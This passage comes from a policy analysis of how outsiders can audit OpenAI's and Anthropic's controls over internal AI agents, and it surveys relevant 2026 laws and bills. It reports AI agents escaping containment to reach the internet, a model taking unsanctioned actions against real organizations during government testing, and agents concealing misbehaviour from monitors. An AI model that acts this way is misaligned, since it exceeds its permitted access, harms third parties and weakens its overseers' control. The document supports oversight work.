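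The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report. Jurkovic and colleagues did not watch anyone answer an alert or stop a run. Their reasoning still matters to an assessor, because a risk rating that is low because the agents are limited is little evidence of good controls, and it can go out of date with the next model. Two organizations could have the same low rating in July, but only the one with working safeguards would still deserve it after its agents improved.

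METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk was low in July but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. SiliconANGLE describes that threshold as progress moving twice as fast as it did before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic believed its models had not crossed it, though with less confidence than before. A threshold for research speed doesn't measure containment, but a company that can't tell whether it has crossed one will have trouble using it to decide when to tighten its controls.

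### Rankings and government testing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, grades developers mainly from public documents and their answers to a questionnaire. The institute can therefore compare companies that would never admit an outside reviewer, and its grading rewards them for publishing their policies. But this method can't establish whether staff follow those policies. Suppose one developer discloses that it has 40 open exceptions, and another has 400 but publishes nothing. The institute can mark the second down for secrecy, but it can't know that the second has ten times as many exceptions.

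Government testers can examine a model more thoroughly than they can examine the company that developed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Because the tests took place on the institute's own systems, they could not show who at Anthropic would have received an alert or how quickly that person would have acted.

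Members of Congress have questioned Anthropic directly, but a letter from a congressional office doesn't by itself compel an answer.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

The public record is now detailed enough to attempt an assessment of the two companies on five elements: change, permissions, alarms, stopping and learning. The table gives each element one or more of four marks. "Demonstrated" means someone outside the company has examined the control in operation. "Stated" means the evidence is the company's own description. "Contradicted" means an incident showed the control missing or failing. "Undisclosed" means the company has not published the information.

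| Element | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Change | **Contradicted:** agents reached the internet again within about a day of the July 7 restart (OpenAI, August 26, 2026) | **Stated:** a formal review comes before internal use of a new model (Anthropic, August 2026). **Contradicted:** nobody had checked test environments for an internet connection (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) |
| Permissions | **Contradicted:** many sandboxes shared one login (OpenAI, August 26, 2026). **Undisclosed:** number and age of exceptions | **Contradicted:** subagents ran without permission checks on a sensitive cluster (Anthropic, August 2026). **Undisclosed:** number and age of exceptions |
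| Alarms | **Demonstrated in part:** outsiders estimated that 75% to 94% of traffic from the stronger models was eligible for monitoring (Claims Journal, October 23, 2026) | **Demonstrated in part:** an outsider tested the monitors from inside (METR, June 2026). **Contradicted:** evaluation intrusions went unnoticed for months (Anthropic, July 30 and September 9, 2026) |
| Stopping | **Contradicted:** staff let a run continue after the June 27 alert. **Stated:** a newer rule tells them to pause if they can't dismiss an alert within 30 minutes (both OpenAI, August 26, 2026) | **Stated:** the company halted all its cyber evaluations the day it found signs of internet access (Anthropic, July 30, 2026). **Undisclosed:** whether on-call staff may stop a run alone |
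| Learning | **Contradicted:** leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know what staff had seen in May (OpenAI, August 26, 2026) | **Stated:** the company investigated its incidents and listed changes (Anthropic, August 31, 2026). **Undisclosed:** how many of its corrective actions are complete |

On this evidence, Anthropic has a somewhat better record on change and learning, but both companies have clear failures with permissions. The difference is too small to rank them reliably, given that most of Anthropic's better marks rest on its own descriptions. Neither company has published enough for outsiders to check how well it reviews changes or closes exceptions.

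Alarms are the only element with any outside demonstration, and also the one outsiders have criticized most, partly because developers have let reviewers in. A company that admitted no reviewers would have fewer recorded criticisms, so an assessor should treat "undisclosed" as a reason for concern.

The marks are dated because an incident in July shows only that a control failed then, and OpenAI has since rewritten several of its rules. To upgrade OpenAI's stopping rule from "stated" to "demonstrated", an assessor would need to examine every emergency alert since August 26 and check whether staff paused each run they could not explain within 30 minutes.

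*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report that shows what such a check might find. A monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it only three minutes later, but the run didn't end until 2.5 hours after that. The case may predate the new rule. If it doesn't, an assessor would ask what the reviewer did during those 2.5 hours.

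### Two levels of disclosure

A developer has legitimate reasons not to publish everything in these records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Internal agents could also read any published description of which systems the monitors don't cover.

One proposal is for the company to publish summary figures on a fixed schedule and give an auditor the operating data behind them.

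| Element | Published every quarter | Given to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Share of important changes reviewed before they took effect | Change files and the automatic record of all changes |
| Permissions | Number of open exceptions, their median age and the oldest | The full register, with systems, reasons and owners |
| Alarms | Monitoring coverage, and median and slowest response times | Which activity the monitors miss, and the record of each alert |
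| Stopping | Stops ordered, and how many managers overruled | The reason for each decision and who made it |
| Learning | Near misses, and share of corrective actions done on time | Investigation reports and proof of each repair |

The auditor mainly confirms that the public figures match the data. Suppose a company publishes monitoring coverage of 90%, but the auditor finds that the company's staff left evaluations out of the total and that including them lowers coverage to 78%. The auditor can publish the corrected figure and explain that it now includes evaluations, without identifying any unmonitored system. This would show investors, regulators and customers that the first figure was misleading while giving an agent almost no useful information.

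Gomez and colleagues list ways to protect the more sensitive level. An auditor might see different material at different tiers, work in a secure room without taking copies out, or have access only for a limited time.

One good objection to this arrangement is that readers may get a conclusion without the evidence for it. This happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR helped by listing what it could and could not discuss. But it also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

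*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that talk of auditing may be premature, because companies don't make standard, cleanly verifiable claims about the risk of losing control and researchers have no settled way to measure it. It adds that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on private judgment.

Cotra's objection is strong for the question of whether a model would try to escape human control, but weaker for the organizational measures in the table. Two auditors with the same records should get nearly the same figures for how long a response took or how old an exception is, though these figures don't prove that a company is safe. Companies also have less reason to redact them, because they are less valuable to competitors than research methods are.

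Both levels also depend on accurate records. Rein notes that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence because they are still fairly poor at concealing misbehavior. As they get better at concealing it, the systems that record their activity will need protection from them, and an auditor will have to test that protection before relying on the logs.

### Assessors who need the company's consent

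On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-member METR team company computers, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' internal design.

春夏冬 describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the first, Anthropic decides what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish anything. At the second, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require them to remove certain kinds of information. They may state publicly whether they thought a removal was justified. METR's team is at the third level, with the widest access and similar publication rights. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether information belongs to a protected category.

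These terms are much better than those for the October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed entirely. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But a veto right can influence reviewers even if the company never uses it. For the November assessment of research speed, Anthropic could still redact any non-public information.

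Critics doubt that any such arrangement can restrain a company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself.

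The reviews are evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. Its evaluators rejected the evidence in one report and cast doubt on the methods in another, even though Anthropic could restrict what they published. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. A bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes their findings, whereas an AI company could decline to renew an agreement. Evaluators might also soften a finding to keep their access, without the company having to do anything.

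Funding can also limit an assessor's independence. Anthropic's definition of independence includes holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. Yet it will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, because the pooled or public funding it would prefer doesn't exist. METR and other nonprofits are discussing funding part of their work inside Anthropic themselves, which would make them more independent, but few organizations can afford to do this.

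Employees who talk to outsiders also need protection. Even an evaluator who works on site can miss what staff are afraid to mention, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals shows why staff might be afraid.

A reviewer without authority can still be useful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the January intrusion while assembling transcripts for METR.

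### Laws in force in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law also protects employees who work on serious risks and report them, and requires developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

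The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody is known to have died or been injured in the containment failures of July 2026. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could plausibly conclude that it did not have to report an escape like the one at OpenAI, and the law does not cover near misses.

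SB 53 also penalizes a developer for breaking its own published framework, so what the state can enforce this way depends on what the developer wrote. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, complained that the company's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a reasonable goal when models change every few months, but if Calvin is right, the state would have little to enforce against Anthropic on internal agents.

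Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Gomez and colleagues explain that the code requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It doesn't specify who must do the checking, so an internal audit team could do it. The code also requires signatories to report serious incidents.

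Its reach over internal agents is uncertain, however, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer might argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model its own engineers use every day.

Neither law requires an independent audit of how a developer reviews changes, grants permissions, answers alarms or stops runs.

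### Bills and other proposals

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Three federal proposals differ in how much they would require of AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties.

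In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also proposed making outside testing and embedded evaluators mandatory. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have already pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge does not give evaluators the power to demand records.

The table shows which of the five elements each measure would cover. The entries for the bills are inferred from their main provisions, and the details could change.

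| Measure | Status | Elements it reaches | Main gap for internal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Learning, through incident reports and protection for staff who report risks | Near misses, and any control the developer leaves out of its framework |
| EU code of practice | In force for signatories | Learning, through incident reports; possibly all five, through checks reported to the board | Unclear coverage of models that never reach the market |
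| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Stopping, through the power to block a model | No binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Change and stopping, at public release | Internal use usually begins before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Potentially all five, through evaluators inside the company | Depends on which records and staff the evaluators can reach |

The SAFE AI Act would help assessors most because its evaluators would not need a developer's invitation. Liability would also give developers a financial reason to consider the harm an escaped agent does to others, as OpenAI's agent did to Hugging Face. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, enough time for about five more major model releases at a rate of one every 110 days.
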